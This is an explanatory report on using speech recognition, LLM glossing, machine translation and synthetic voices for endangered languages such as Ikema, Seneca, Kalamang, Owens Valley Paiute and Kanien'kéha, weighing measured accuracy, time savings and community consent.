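Ikema has about 1,300 speakers, most of them over 60, in three villages in the Miyako Islands of Okinawa. Taguchi and colleagues assembled 6.33 hours of transcribed speech, in 17,091 clips, from a dictionary, some audiobooks and nearly twenty years of fieldwork. They fine-tuned each of three base models twice, once to write *kana*, the Japanese syllable characters that Ikema speakers more often use, and once to write Roman letters.

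| Base model | Parameters | Character error rate, *kana* | Character error rate, Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, small | 300 million | 20.9% | 14.8% |
| XLS-R, large | 1 billion | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| MMS | 1 billion | 21.9% | 19.0% |

The smallest model performed best in both scripts. It also trained in about 10 hours, compared with more than 50 for each of the others, and takes up a third of the disk space. That helps a language office with one modest computer. But the result does not prove that the larger models did worse because of their size. Taguchi and colleagues trained the small model on 16 clips at a time and the larger ones on only 4, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

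The best error rate, 14.8%, probably overstates the recognizer's accuracy. One man supplied most of the speech, so the test clips mostly contain a voice the model was trained on. The scores in the two scripts are also hard to compare, because a *kana* character usually stands for a whole syllable, and one misheard vowel makes the whole character wrong. Choosing a script for the recognizer also favours that script, and some Ikema speakers find *kana* hard to read.

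Taguchi and colleagues then tested whether drafts from the small *kana* model save time. They took a new five-minute recording, marked 121 stretches of speech in it, and gave it to two people who had learned Ikema as adults. One had worked on the language for 19 years and the other for less than a year. The expert transcribed the first half unaided and corrected drafts of the second half. The learner did the opposite.

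The halves were not quite equal, at 110.12 and 107.52 seconds of speech, so the times need adjusting before anyone compares them:

| | Expert, unaided | Expert, with drafts | Learner, unaided | Learner, with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes:seconds) | 11:36 | 9:43 | 30:49 | 25:00 |
| Speech transcribed (seconds) | 110.12 | 107.52 | 107.52 | 110.12 |
| Work per hour of speech (hours) | 6.3 | 5.4 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
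| Work for 100 hours of speech (hours) | 630 | 540 | 1,720 | 1,360 |

On these figures, drafts would save the expert about 90 hours and the learner about 360 hours on a 100-hour archive. If the 100 hours included pauses in the same proportion as the test recording, the savings would fall to about 65 and 260 hours. Training and installing the recognizer could take up much of the time the expert saves. The net saving would be larger for a learner, or for an archive with thousands of hours of recordings.

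The estimate extrapolates from less than four minutes of speech and only two annotators, neither a native speaker. Each used drafts for a different half of the speech. A harder half would have slowed one person's aided work and the other's unaided work, so it cannot explain why both worked faster with drafts. But Taguchi and colleagues did not check whether the drafts affected the accuracy of the finished transcripts. Both annotators also started with the speech already marked out and were allowed to have heard the recording before, which helps to explain why even the learner was much faster than the usual 40 hours.

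Daul and colleagues report a larger time saving for Yan-nhangu. Bowern corrected draft transcripts of four minutes of speech, taking five minutes per minute of speech compared with a usual rate of about 15. However, the 15-minute figure was estimated rather than timed, and Bowern had transcribed the same recordings years earlier.

### Transcribing as a way of learning

Correcting a speech recognizer's draft can be faster than transcribing from scratch, though some people would rather work without one. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues tested drafts in Seneca, an Iroquoian language of New York State and Ontario that had roughly 50 elderly first-language speakers at the time. They timed five Seneca learners from the community and five linguists as each transcribed one 45-second clip unaided and then corrected a draft of another. The recognizer had a word error rate of about 51%, but nine of the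 ten people worked faster with its draft, and all ten produced more accurate transcripts. The linguists, most of whom knew little Seneca, saved an average of 24.6 minutes, compared with 4.3 minutes for the community members. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone did the unaided clip first.

Three of the five community members found the drafts easier to work with, but four still preferred to transcribe unaided. One said that working alone "really tests my knowledge and understanding of the language". Another would accept drafts of children's stories but wanted to transcribe ceremonial recordings from scratch, to absorb their meaning.

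In both the Seneca and the Ikema tests, drafts saved the most time for the people who knew the language least. That is a benefit if they are linguists hired to clear a backlog, but for young members of the community, the hours of careful listening may be part of their education, and a draft takes some of those hours away. A learner is also less likely than an expert to notice when a plausible draft is wrong.

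*Learning Through Transcription* (Bettinson and Bird, 2022) describes software designed around this idea for Aboriginal communities in northern Australia. The prototype suggests words that may occur in a clip, and the learner decides whether they do. A wrong suggestion is still useful, because telling similar words apart is good practice. A learner who gets stuck can send a video question to a fluent speaker, whose answer stays attached to that point in the recording.

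In *Sparse Transcription*, Bird (2020) also questions whether a full transcript should be the goal, since full transcription fits poorly with the data and skills that communities have. A sparse transcript marks only the words that matter, such as names of places, plants and ancestors. That would be enough to find the grandfather's flood story, but not to write a grammar or train most speech recognizers.

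A language office could mix methods. It could use AI-generated drafts to transcribe council meetings and radio programs, and have apprentices transcribe stories by ear, ideally with an elder in the room.

### Large multilingual recognizers

A community can skip most of this work if a company already has a model that transcribes the community's language well. Meta's Omnilingual ASR is the most ambitious attempt so far. Keren and colleagues report that its largest version got at most 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the 1,570 languages in one comparison. For the 546 languages with less than ten hours of training data, which probably include many endangered ones, the average character error rate was 18%, and only 195 had a rate below 10%.

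Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of speech. One version of the model had a character error rate of 2.9% on the MMS recordings, which are largely New Testament readings, and 20.3% on the answers that Meta's partners had newly recorded. Some of this gap must come from having less training data for the newer languages, but a community with tapes of casual conversation should expect an error rate closer to 20.3%.

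Keren and colleagues tested Omnilingual ASR on new languages by leaving 32 languages out of its training data, then giving it ten transcribed clips as examples each time. Its average character error rate was 14.4%, about the same as that of the best Ikema model after fine-tuning on hours of speech. But half of the 32 languages have plenty of recordings, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model would handle a small language with unusual sounds.

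Later tests by other teams also found that fine-tuning can improve accuracy. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The largest Omnilingual model had an average word error rate of 52.3% on this speech as released, and the best fine-tuned version reduced it to 31.5%. The improvement ranged from 48.5 percentage points for Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, to none for Lingala. In *Hard to Be Heard* (2026), models without fine-tuning did little better than chance on two endangered languages with complex sound systems, while small CTC models adapted to each language's sounds could match or beat much larger systems.

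General-purpose AI models are catching up with speech recognizers fine-tuned for particular languages. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026), Google's Gemma 4, without fine-tuning, made about as many word errors in Ghanaian languages as recognizers fine-tuned for them. The fine-tuned recognizers got more characters right, but both they and Gemma 4 got more than half of the words wrong.

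Even a fairly accurate transcript can miss sounds that are important in a language. *Mai Ho'omāuna i ka 'Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella et al., 2024) reports that Whisper, which was trained on 338 hours of Hawaiian speech but no Hawaiian text, had a word error rate of about 22% in Hawaiian. Adding a separate model trained on 1.5 million words of Hawaiian writing to favour likely sequences of letters reduced this to about 20%. Whisper often missed glottal stops and long vowels, which distinguish one Hawaiian word from another and have no letters in English spelling.

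Before building its own speech recognition model, a language office can transcribe ten minutes of its recordings by hand and compare the result with an existing model's transcript. The sample should include every dialect, since a model can fail on a dialect that was rare in its training data, as Te Hiku Media found with Māori.

### Word-by-word annotation

A transcript is of limited use to someone who does not know the language. Linguists therefore add a format called interlinear glossed text. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LINGGYM*, describe its usual four lines: the sentence as people write it, the same sentence split into meaningful parts, a label or "gloss" for each part, and a translation. Here are the last three for a sentence in Jungar Tuvan, a Turkic variety that people speak in the Altay region of Xinjiang, China:

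| Line | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | jïlgï-nan | iyi | joon | bar |
| Gloss | horse-ABL | two | big | EXIST |
| Translation | "(We) have two big horses." | | | |

ABL marks a case ending that often means "from", and EXIST marks a word meaning roughly "there is". An annotator has to choose a label like these for every part of every word.

In *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation*, Liang, Mawkanuli and Levow (2026) tried to automate the gloss line. Of 895 annotated sentences from fieldwork between 1987 and 1995, they used 760 for training and 135 for testing. A small neural network learned to label the parts of words and got 47.4% of them right. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, then corrected the network's labels using similar sentences that people had already annotated. The best of the four language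 models tested, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, raised accuracy to 69.8% with 15 examples.

The examples mattered more than the small network. Without a first attempt, the DeepSeek model scored 11.8% when given three random sentences, 50.6% with three similar sentences, and 65.8% with ten. Including the first attempt added only about four points to the best result.

Three of the four language models did worse when Liang and colleagues also gave them a complete list of word parts and meanings. The long list may have distracted the models from the examples, but Liang and colleagues tried only one layout and do not conclude that dictionaries are useless. Yang and colleagues found that, in 18 languages, glosses and explanations from a grammar book did help models choose a missing word from four options. However, that task is much easier, and the explanation covered the exact point being tested.

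The two stages made different mistakes. In a breakdown of 381 word parts, the small network labelled 92% of grammatical parts correctly, but only 3% of the vocabulary items that appeared five times or fewer in its training data. The language model raised accuracy on these rare items to 43% but lowered accuracy on grammatical parts to 87%. The averages in this breakdown are higher than the overall scores, so it shows where the gains came from more reliably than how large they were. A project could keep the small network's labels for grammatical endings and use the language model only for rare words.

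An accuracy of 69.8% leaves about four wrong labels in an average Tuvan sentence, which has around 14 parts. Liang and colleagues also assumed that a person had already transcribed each sentence and split its words correctly. They did not measure whether correcting the labels was quicker than starting afresh, and the three linguists who tried a similar tool in *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* thought it was not. At this level of accuracy, someone who knows the language should check the draft labels before they enter the archive.

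### Sending recordings to a commercial service

The fee for machine transcription or annotation is usually small compared with the cost of people's time. The bigger problem is that a company receives the material and may keep it under terms the speakers never saw.

The Tuvan sentences came from data covered by agreements that restrict sharing raw material. Liang and colleagues published only summary figures and anonymized examples, and they raise concerns about data control and how little commercial services disclose about their training data. But a language model must receive a sentence to annotate it, and in this design every request also includes examples. With 15 examples for each, annotating the 135 test sentences would mean sending 2,025 example sentences, counting repeats, from a training set of only 760. An office that sends a few sentences a day to a commercial service could hand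 over most of its annotated collection within months.

Running a model locally avoids this, with a modest loss of accuracy. Gemma 3, which anyone can download and run on a powerful workstation, reached 64.4% in the same two-stage test, about five points below the DeepSeek model.

The same problem is more serious with audio, which carries the speaker's voice as well as the words. Wong and colleagues ran Whisper on Google's cloud computers, although Whisper can also run offline. One of the five people they interviewed wanted the recordings released only after death, while another wanted them open to everyone without further permission. Processing a file on a rented computer is different from releasing it, but the first speaker might reasonably want to be asked about both.

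With Easper, only the training sample has to go to the cloud. An office can therefore train on recordings whose speakers have agreed to the upload, such as word lists and everyday talk, and transcribe everything else on its own laptop. If no recording may leave the building, the office can buy or borrow a graphics card for training. Daul and colleagues trained each of their Yan-nhangu models on a single card in less than two hours.

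## Translating and generating text with little data

Translation software could let a grandchild read a letter in a language she never learned, or give a teacher more stories than the remaining speakers have time to write. Because text in endangered languages is so scarce, developers have tried three approaches.

Developers can train a translation model on whatever parallel sentences exist, meaning sentences paired with their translations. They can also leave a large language model unchanged and put dictionary entries, grammar passages and translated examples in its prompt, the text it receives with each request. A third option is to combine a language model with grammar rules that people have written as a computer program.

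| Route | What it needs | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on parallel sentences | Thousands of pairs, preferably tens of thousands | Languages with a Bible translation and some other text | Output imitates the style of the training text |
| Prompting with a dictionary and grammar | A dictionary and a few hundred translated examples | Languages that linguists have described but few people write | Fluent sentences can be wrong |
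| Rules with a language model | Someone who knows the grammar and someone who can program | Languages with almost no text, especially for beginners | Cannot express anything the rules leave out |

Li, Zhao and Scarton compared prompting with fine-tuning in 20 under-represented languages in *It's All About In-Context Learning!*. Fine-tuning a small part of the model had limited effect when both the language and its script were nearly absent from the model's original training data, but prompts that linked the text to a better-known language worked well. Borrowing examples from a related language is less promising, since *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation* (2026) found that the gains were often modest and depended on how the researchers built the examples.

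### How chrF scores a translation

Most of these studies use chrF, which compares short runs of characters in the output with those in a reference translation. For each length from one to six characters, the software counts the runs that the two texts share. Precision (P) is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. The software averages each over the six lengths and combines them, giving recall more weight:

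chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages*, give the Owens Valley Paiute sentence *nüü pahabi-ti*, "I am swimming". Suppose this is the reference and a system writes *nüü pahabi-wei*, "I will swim". Ignoring spaces, the two share 11 characters, out of 13 in the output and 12 in the reference. They share five six-character runs, out of eight in the output and seven in the reference. Averaged over run lengths from one to six, precision (P) is 0.72 and recall (R) is 0.80, so chrF is 0.78.

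Now suppose the system writes *pahabi-ti nüü*. All the words are correct, and Paiute allows the pronoun after the verb, but the score is only 0.76, so the translation with the wrong tense scores higher than the correct one. Over hundreds of sentences, such scoring errors partly cancel out, which makes chrF useful for comparing systems on the same test, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is safe to teach. A variant called chrF++ also counts matching words and pairs of words, so its scores can't be compared directly with chrF scores.

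### Omnilingual MT and its 1,600 languages

Meta has gone furthest with the training approach. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's family of machine translation (MT) models, which cover more than 1,600 languages. The training data include Bible translations, dictionaries, web pages and sentences that other models translated.

Quality depended heavily on the number of parallel sentences. It improved noticeably at about 40,000 pairs, roughly a Bible plus one other source, and again at a million. The Hula group's 12,124 pairs would fall well below the first of these points. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, had these average chrF++ scores on a new test set that covers 275 languages:

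| Parallel sentences available | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Most endangered languages belong in the last two rows. The scores also fall faster for translation out of English than into it. Some of the difference between the columns may come from the metric, which can score some languages lower than others for translations of the same quality, but people who rated a sample of translations found a similar though smaller gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave translations from better-resourced languages into poorly resourced ones an average of 2.99, and translations in the opposite direction an average of 3.26.

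Alastruey and colleagues estimate that, of the 1,600 languages, the 8-billion-parameter model can convey the core meaning of most sentences into English for 440, about twice as many as Meta's previous system. It reaches a "good" standard for only about 130, no more than the previous system did. These estimates come from an automatic score on the Gospel of John, and the training data included other books of the Bible, so results on a fishing story or a council meeting would probably be worse. For translation into the smaller languages, the team reports that none of its automatic scores properly measures grammar or naturalness, and that all the models it tested tended to produce text in the wrong language.

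Overall, people rated the new models at 3.38, compared with 2.67 for the strongest competing systems. Alastruey and colleagues call that a jump from "useless" to "useful" for many pairs of languages, but they consider 4 the score of a really good translation. The models still failed almost completely on some pairs. Most translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language with several hundred thousand speakers, got the lowest possible rating.

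The team also acknowledges that its Bible data can make the output sound unnatural, as happened with Nheengatu. The Gospels contain little of the everyday language a young parent needs, such as how to tell a child to put her shoes on.

A community with a few thousand sentence pairs can improve such a model in two ways, which Alastruey and colleagues tested on 20 of the hardest languages. Fine-tuning raised the score for translating out of English from 24.1 to 28.9 but slightly lowered the score for translating into English, from 29.9 to 29.0. Searching the existing pairs for sentences similar to the one being translated, and adding them to the prompt, raised the scores to 26.8 out of English and 36.2 into it, without any training. Searching is the better first experiment for an office that mainly wants to read its archive in English. It also lets the office delete a speaker's sentences from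 the collection without retraining a model.

Many elders are more fluent in Spanish, Indonesian or another national language than in English, so Alastruey and colleagues sometimes paired a small language with one of those instead of English. A community that starts collecting translations should pair its own language with the one its best speakers also know well.

### Translating from a grammar book

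Linguists have written grammars of thousands of languages, often with a word list and several hundred translated examples. If a model could use such a book to learn to translate, many communities would not need to collect a large set of sentences first.

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could translate Kalamang, a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a dictionary and some translated sentences. Kalamang had almost no presence on the web, so the models were very unlikely to have learned it in training. The best model scored 0.447 from Kalamang into English and 0.458 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 0.516 and 0.570.

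Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) recall in *Speaking of Language* that one of their labs later tested grammar books for 16 languages and found translations into English from some of them "almost usable", with chrF++ scores between 25 and 55. A reader could not rely on a translation scoring near 25 for much more than the topic.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar book's translated examples from its explanations of grammar and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. They report similar results for Nepali and Guarani, and recommend that people who want translation software for such languages collect parallel sentences rather than write more linguistic description.

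Grammars are still useful, because people learn from them and linguists need them for other work. Models may also do better when someone restates the rules more explicitly. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which grammar rules improved translation after experts rewrote them in a form like computer code.

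Part of the trouble may be that models handle familiar kinds of grammar better than unfamiliar ones. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) asked models to rearrange English sentences according to the rules of invented languages. The models did better with patterns common among the world's languages than with rare ones, even though a rare order, such as object first and subject last, is in principle no harder to produce than any other. If the same bias affects translation, a grammar book's explanations would help least with a language's most unusual features.

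### The 2026 reinforcement-learning study

In June 2026 a team in Zurich and Belfast tried to train models to make better use of such materials. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained two small models on some languages and tested them on others. Each prompt contained:

- a short description of the language and where people speak it
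- the sentence to translate
- two dictionary entries for each word in the sentence
- three or five translated sentences with similar words
- two passages from a grammar, where one was available
- a request to reason step by step before giving the translation

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. Here the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the software rewarded each with its chrF score, from 0 to 1. An answer with no readable final translation got zero. The software then compared each reward with the average for the eight and adjusted the model to favour the better answers. The team compared this method with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference translation.

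The main tests used five languages unrelated to those in the training data: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. One of the two models, Qwen3-4B, had these chrF scores for translation out of English:

| Version of the model | Kalamang | Average of the five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Supervised training | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Supervised training slightly improved the score for Kalamang but halved the average across the five languages. The supervised model did worse than the untrained one in the other four and scored just 0.01 in Kachin. Šnajdr and colleagues report overall averages of 0.23 for both the untrained and supervised models and 0.33 for reinforcement learning. These averages hide this decline because they also include varieties of Romansh, a group of languages from Switzerland that made up much of the training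 data. Reinforcement learning still did better when Romansh was excluded, and the second model showed the same pattern.

The study also supports Aycock's finding about grammar. Šnajdr and colleagues retrained the model with one kind of material missing each time. For English into Kalamang, removing the dictionary lowered the score by 8.4 points out of 100, removing the example sentences lowered it by 7.3, and removing the grammar passages lowered it by only 1.5. If the aim is translation software, a project with money for one more month of fieldwork should therefore probably spend it on collecting words and translated sentences.

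A score of 0.35 is still far too low for unsupervised use. A much larger model reached 0.458 in 2023, and the human learner scored 0.570. The new model has only about 4 billion parameters, so its lower score is not evidence against the training method, and it is small enough to run on an office's own computer. But Šnajdr and colleagues did not have speakers evaluate the output, and they did not test whether correcting it is faster than translating by hand.

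Translation from Kalamang into English scored 0.38. For one sentence, the correct translation was "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With the dictionary and examples, the model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", which is close. A version trained the same way but not given these materials wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound." Both outputs are fluent English, so a reader who knew no Kalamang could not tell which was more accurate.

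### Synthetic training sentences

Another way to use a grammar book is to generate more training data from it. Ravikumar and colleagues extracted real sentences, word lists and rules from three grammars. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replace one word in each sentence and adjust the grammar to fit. From 400 real sentences they could produce up to about 8,000 synthetic ones, which they used to fine-tune the same model to translate into English.

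They tested 32 versions for each of three languages: Kalamang, Tuatschin (a Romansh dialect) and Mandan, a critically endangered language from Fort Berthold in North Dakota. The chrF++ scores were:

| Language | Trained on real sentences only | Synthetic sentences, average version | Synthetic sentences, best version | Grammar sections in the prompt, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 12.7 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 27.8 |
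| Tuatschin | 26.4 | 25.4 | 31.7 | 23.5 |
| Mandan | 13.1 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 11.2 |

Synthetic sentences helped Kalamang on average, but putting sections of the grammar in the prompt helped much more. For Mandan, 84% of the versions did worse than training on real sentences alone. The best versions look encouraging, but some of their lead is probably luck, because the team chose the highest of 32 test scores. An office that tried the method once could not count on getting the best version.

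Mandan words contain a lot of grammatical information, so replacing one word correctly is difficult. Some synthetic sentences contained verbs with endings they cannot take. With the most synthetic data, the Mandan model began to produce grammatical labels instead of translations. Ravikumar and colleagues did not release their translation systems because their quality was too low for use without community validation.

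Anyone who generates sentences by machine should keep them in a separate, clearly labeled file. Otherwise, a linguist who finds them in an archive in 20 years might mistake a machine's error for something a speaker said.

All three books have licences that allow reuse, but as with old recordings, permission to copy is little evidence that the speakers agreed to a new use. Tanzer and colleagues report that the Kalamang community agreed to computational use of its materials. Ravikumar and colleagues did not contact the Tuatschin or Mandan communities.

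### Coleman's rule-based Paiute translator

Jared Coleman and his colleagues had almost no Owens Valley Paiute text to train a model on. Their 2024 translator therefore uses a sentence builder, a program containing a small vocabulary and rules for combining the words, instead of using a language model to write the Paiute.

Suppose a user wants to say that a jackrabbit is eating a worm. The user picks a subject, *kamü* (jackrabbit), and then an ending that shows whether it is near the speaker (*-ii*) or distant (*-uu*). The object, *wo'abi* (worm), takes different endings for the same distinction. The verb needs a tense ending and a prefix that matches the object. After every choice, the program removes options that would break a rule. One possible result is *kamü-uu wo'abi-neika a-düka-ti*.

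A language model first breaks the English sentence into simple statements, each with a subject, a verb and sometimes an object. The builder turns these into Paiute. The system then translates the Paiute back into English so that the user can see how much of the meaning was kept. For "My brother and I went hiking", one version produced *mia-ku [brother]-uu. nüü mia-ku*, which means "The brother went. I went." The vocabulary had no word for "brother", so the program left the English in brackets. The language model left out the hiking when it simplified the sentence.

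The system guarantees that its output follows the rules and uses only words from the list, apart from the English words in brackets. It cannot guarantee that the rules are right, that a sentence matches what the user meant, or that it makes sense. The builder's random sentences include *nobi-uu kwisha'i-ku*, "That house sneezed." A teacher may find such sentences useful as exercises, but should warn the class that nobody talks like that.

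It cannot express most of a normal conversation. The 2024 version drops adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and indirect objects such as "to my grandmother". Translating from Paiute into English also loses meaning. "The jackrabbit is eating the worm" is a correct translation of the Paiute sentence above, but it omits that the worm is here and the jackrabbit is not. English does not normally mark this, so a learner relying only on the translation could miss one of the most distinctive features of Paiute.

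Coleman and colleagues judged 98 of 100 random Paiute sentences to have accurate English translations. For English into Paiute, they compared each original sentence with its translation back into English, using software that scores similarity of meaning. Simple sentences such as "I read" averaged 0.94 and more complex ones 0.83, while unrelated sentences averaged 0.57. These scores overstate the system's accuracy, because a word it leaves in English is unchanged when the sentence is translated back. "Birds will migrate and return" scored 0.94 although the system's vocabulary included neither verb.

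Even so, the visible gap is an advantage over a chatbot that fills it with something invented. WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* reports that Coleman brought in native speakers and teachers to help instruct the tool, which is still at an early stage. In 2026, Coleman and six co-authors published a comparison of several ways to use language models for extremely low-resource languages, including combining them with rules.

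Writing the rules requires expert knowledge, and each new kind of sentence adds work. The method suits a beginners' course, where the teacher already wants a limited vocabulary and a fixed set of patterns, but it would be a poor choice for translating a newspaper.

### General chatbots and the M-GATE test

Many people will skip all three routes and ask a general chatbot. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 language models in August 2026 on 30 languages, including Cusco-Collao Quechua, Guarani and Fijian. All three authors work for the translation company RWS.

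In one task, a model translated English sentences into each language and back. Three other models compared the result with the original, and the team checked the models' judgments against those of professional annotators. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with a language's share of web text. In the collection of web pages that Burkert and colleagues used to measure this share, English makes up about 41% of pages and Fijian about 0.0001%. Translations were much worse for languages with little text, but the gap has been shrinking with successive models.

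The other task was to judge whether sentences written by linguists were grammatical. The models did badly, even those that translated competently. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linguists had chosen difficult sentences, so models may misjudge ordinary text less often. But the models tended to accept ungrammatical sentences more than they rejected grammatical ones, so a chatbot checking a learner's homework may accept her mistakes.

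Translating a sentence into another language and back can also hide errors. A model might write poor Fijian and still recover the original English, much as Coleman's system recovers words it never translated, so only someone who reads Fijian can judge the Fijian translation.

These languages are also easier cases than most endangered ones. Quechua and Guarani have millions of speakers, and Fijian has hundreds of thousands. To be included, a language needed a settled spelling and a widely accepted standard, which many endangered languages lack. Results for all 30 languages have probably improved since August, because AI companies have released newer models, but those improvements are weak evidence about how well the models handle a language with 50 speakers and no web pages.

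When a chatbot writes a story from scratch, a reviewer has no original to compare it with, so they have to check the content as well as the grammar. People have already sold books of unchecked chatbot text and filled web pages with it. A rule-based program is a safer source of practice sentences, and a fluent speaker is a much better source of stories.

### Translating into the language or out of it

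Translation out of an endangered language mostly helps people who cannot read it. Descendants can get the gist of a great-grandmother's letter, and an archivist can search 3,000 transcripts for mentions of a flood. It also exposes the people in the records, because a rough English version makes a family's quarrel or the location of a burial ground much easier for strangers to find. Permission to transcribe a recording should therefore not automatically cover translating it and putting the translation online.

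Errors in this direction can misrepresent the speakers. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media told WHYY that he entered a Māori sentence meaning "Men and women hold on to the land" into a popular translation tool, which returned "white man, white woman, keep the land". A mistake like that could do serious and immediate harm in a land claim or a medical interview, so those settings need a qualified interpreter. When a reader is searching an archive, the same mistake wastes a few minutes, provided they check the original before quoting it.

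Machine translation into the language can serve its speakers more directly, by giving them health notices, school materials and phone menus that would otherwise exist only in a larger language. It also appeals to companies and governments that want to show support for a language without paying translators. Speakers and learners then have to put up with the output.

Models are weaker at translating into an endangered language than out of it, and errors in this direction are usually worse for learners. An English speaker can often tell when an English translation is garbled, but a beginner can't spot a garbled Paiute sentence because she doesn't yet know the language well enough. She may memorize it, use it with her children and post it online, where a developer may collect it as training data. If the language has only a dozen elderly speakers, she might go months before anyone corrects her.

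The danger of translation mistakes depends largely on how many people can catch them. Hula still has thousands of speakers, so if the planned market app mistranslates a price, the buyer or seller will probably notice at once. With so many potential reviewers, machine drafts from English could be reasonable. Where only a few elders are fluent, checking each draft takes some of their limited time, and they may get more done by translating twenty useful sentences themselves than by correcting two hundred bad ones.

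## Synthetic voices and tools for learners

Learners can see a correct sentence and still not know how to pronounce it. Students in Ontario had this problem with Kawennón:nis, a program that conjugates verbs in Kanien'kéha (Mohawk), and often asked whether it could include audio. The program produces 247,450 verb forms. In *Requirements and Motivations of Low-Resource Speech Synthesis for Language Revitalization*, Pine, Wells and colleagues (2022) estimated that recording them all would take a teacher out of the classroom for about a year. The finished program should have more than a million forms, which would take nearly five years to record at the same pace.

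The team therefore built synthetic voices for Kanien'kéha and for two languages of British Columbia, Gitksan and SENĆOŦEN.

### How text becomes speech

Someone first reads sentences aloud, and rules written for the language convert the spelling into symbols for sounds. A program called a forced aligner works out when each sound starts and ends in the recording. A model, in this case FastSpeech2, learns from these examples to predict the length and pitch of each sound. It then predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time. A second model, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audio.

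In *senòn:wes*, "you like it", the colon marks a long vowel. With spectrogram columns of 12 milliseconds each, the model might give the first *e* 7 columns and the long vowel 20, or 240 milliseconds. If it gave the long vowel only 8, a learner would hear a short vowel and copy it, even if every other sound was right.

An earlier design, Tacotron2, has to learn which part of the text goes with which part of the audio. If it is trained on too little speech, it fails to learn this and may skip or repeat words. Pine and colleagues compared it with FastSpeech2 on English, using parts of a 24-hour collection of recordings. Listeners rated a FastSpeech2 voice trained on one hour of speech about as natural as a Tacotron2 voice trained on ten, and every Tacotron2 voice trained on less than ten hours was unintelligible. Only 28 people's ratings were counted, and they varied widely, so the test could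 easily have missed a real difference in naturalness. The results also may not hold for other languages. *OpenBibleTTS* criticizes studies that simulate scarcity by using part of a large collection, because they don't reproduce the inconsistent spelling and missing sounds of collections that were small to begin with.

Training a voice partly on speech from other languages has had mixed results. Pine and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on English, Kanien'kéha and Gitksan together, but Kanien'kéha listeners preferred the voice trained from scratch in 81.7% of comparisons. Wang, Yang and colleagues found in *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi’kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) that training on all three languages at once could beat training on each alone, especially when data were scarce. The results may differ because these three languages are related and similar in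 structure, while English, Kanien'kéha and Gitksan are unrelated. Pooling also means that a Maliseet speaker's recordings help to build a Mi'kmaq voice, and developers should ask the speaker about this before they train the model.

### How much speech is enough

Half an hour of clear speech can produce a usable voice, though a few hours is safer. Two later projects extend the Canadian results. *Towards low-resource text-to-speech generation for Indigenous Pacific Northwest languages* (Alper, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for Haida, a language of Alaska and British Columbia. At the University of Waikato in New Zealand, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built a voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (Telkom University, 2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports the test of that voice.

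| Voice | Speech used | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENĆOŦEN | 26 minutes | No listening test | None |
| Haida | About 30 minutes | One linguist on the team | 89% on average across nine measures, such as the accuracy of particular sounds |
| Gitksan | 35 minutes | 12 speakers, teachers, learners and linguists | 3.56 out of 5, against 4.63 for real recordings |
| Kanien'kéha | 3.46 hours | 6 people from similar groups | Preferred to an older type of synthetic voice in 72% of comparisons |
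| Waikato-Maniapoto Māori | Under 8 hours | 68 fluent speakers | Listeners told real from synthetic 65% of the time |

These results can't be ranked, because each team asked a different question. The Māori result is the strongest, since guessing would have been right about half the time. The Haida score is based on 14 sentences from a phrasebook by the woman whose voice the team used, and some of those sentences may also have been in the training recordings.

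The fluent speakers best able to judge a synthetic voice usually have the least time. SENĆOŦEN has fewer than ten fluent speakers, and Pine and colleagues did not manage to run a test with them. Communities told the team that approval from a few respected speakers would be enough in practice. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to use a voice in class, although it will not reveal small differences between two models.

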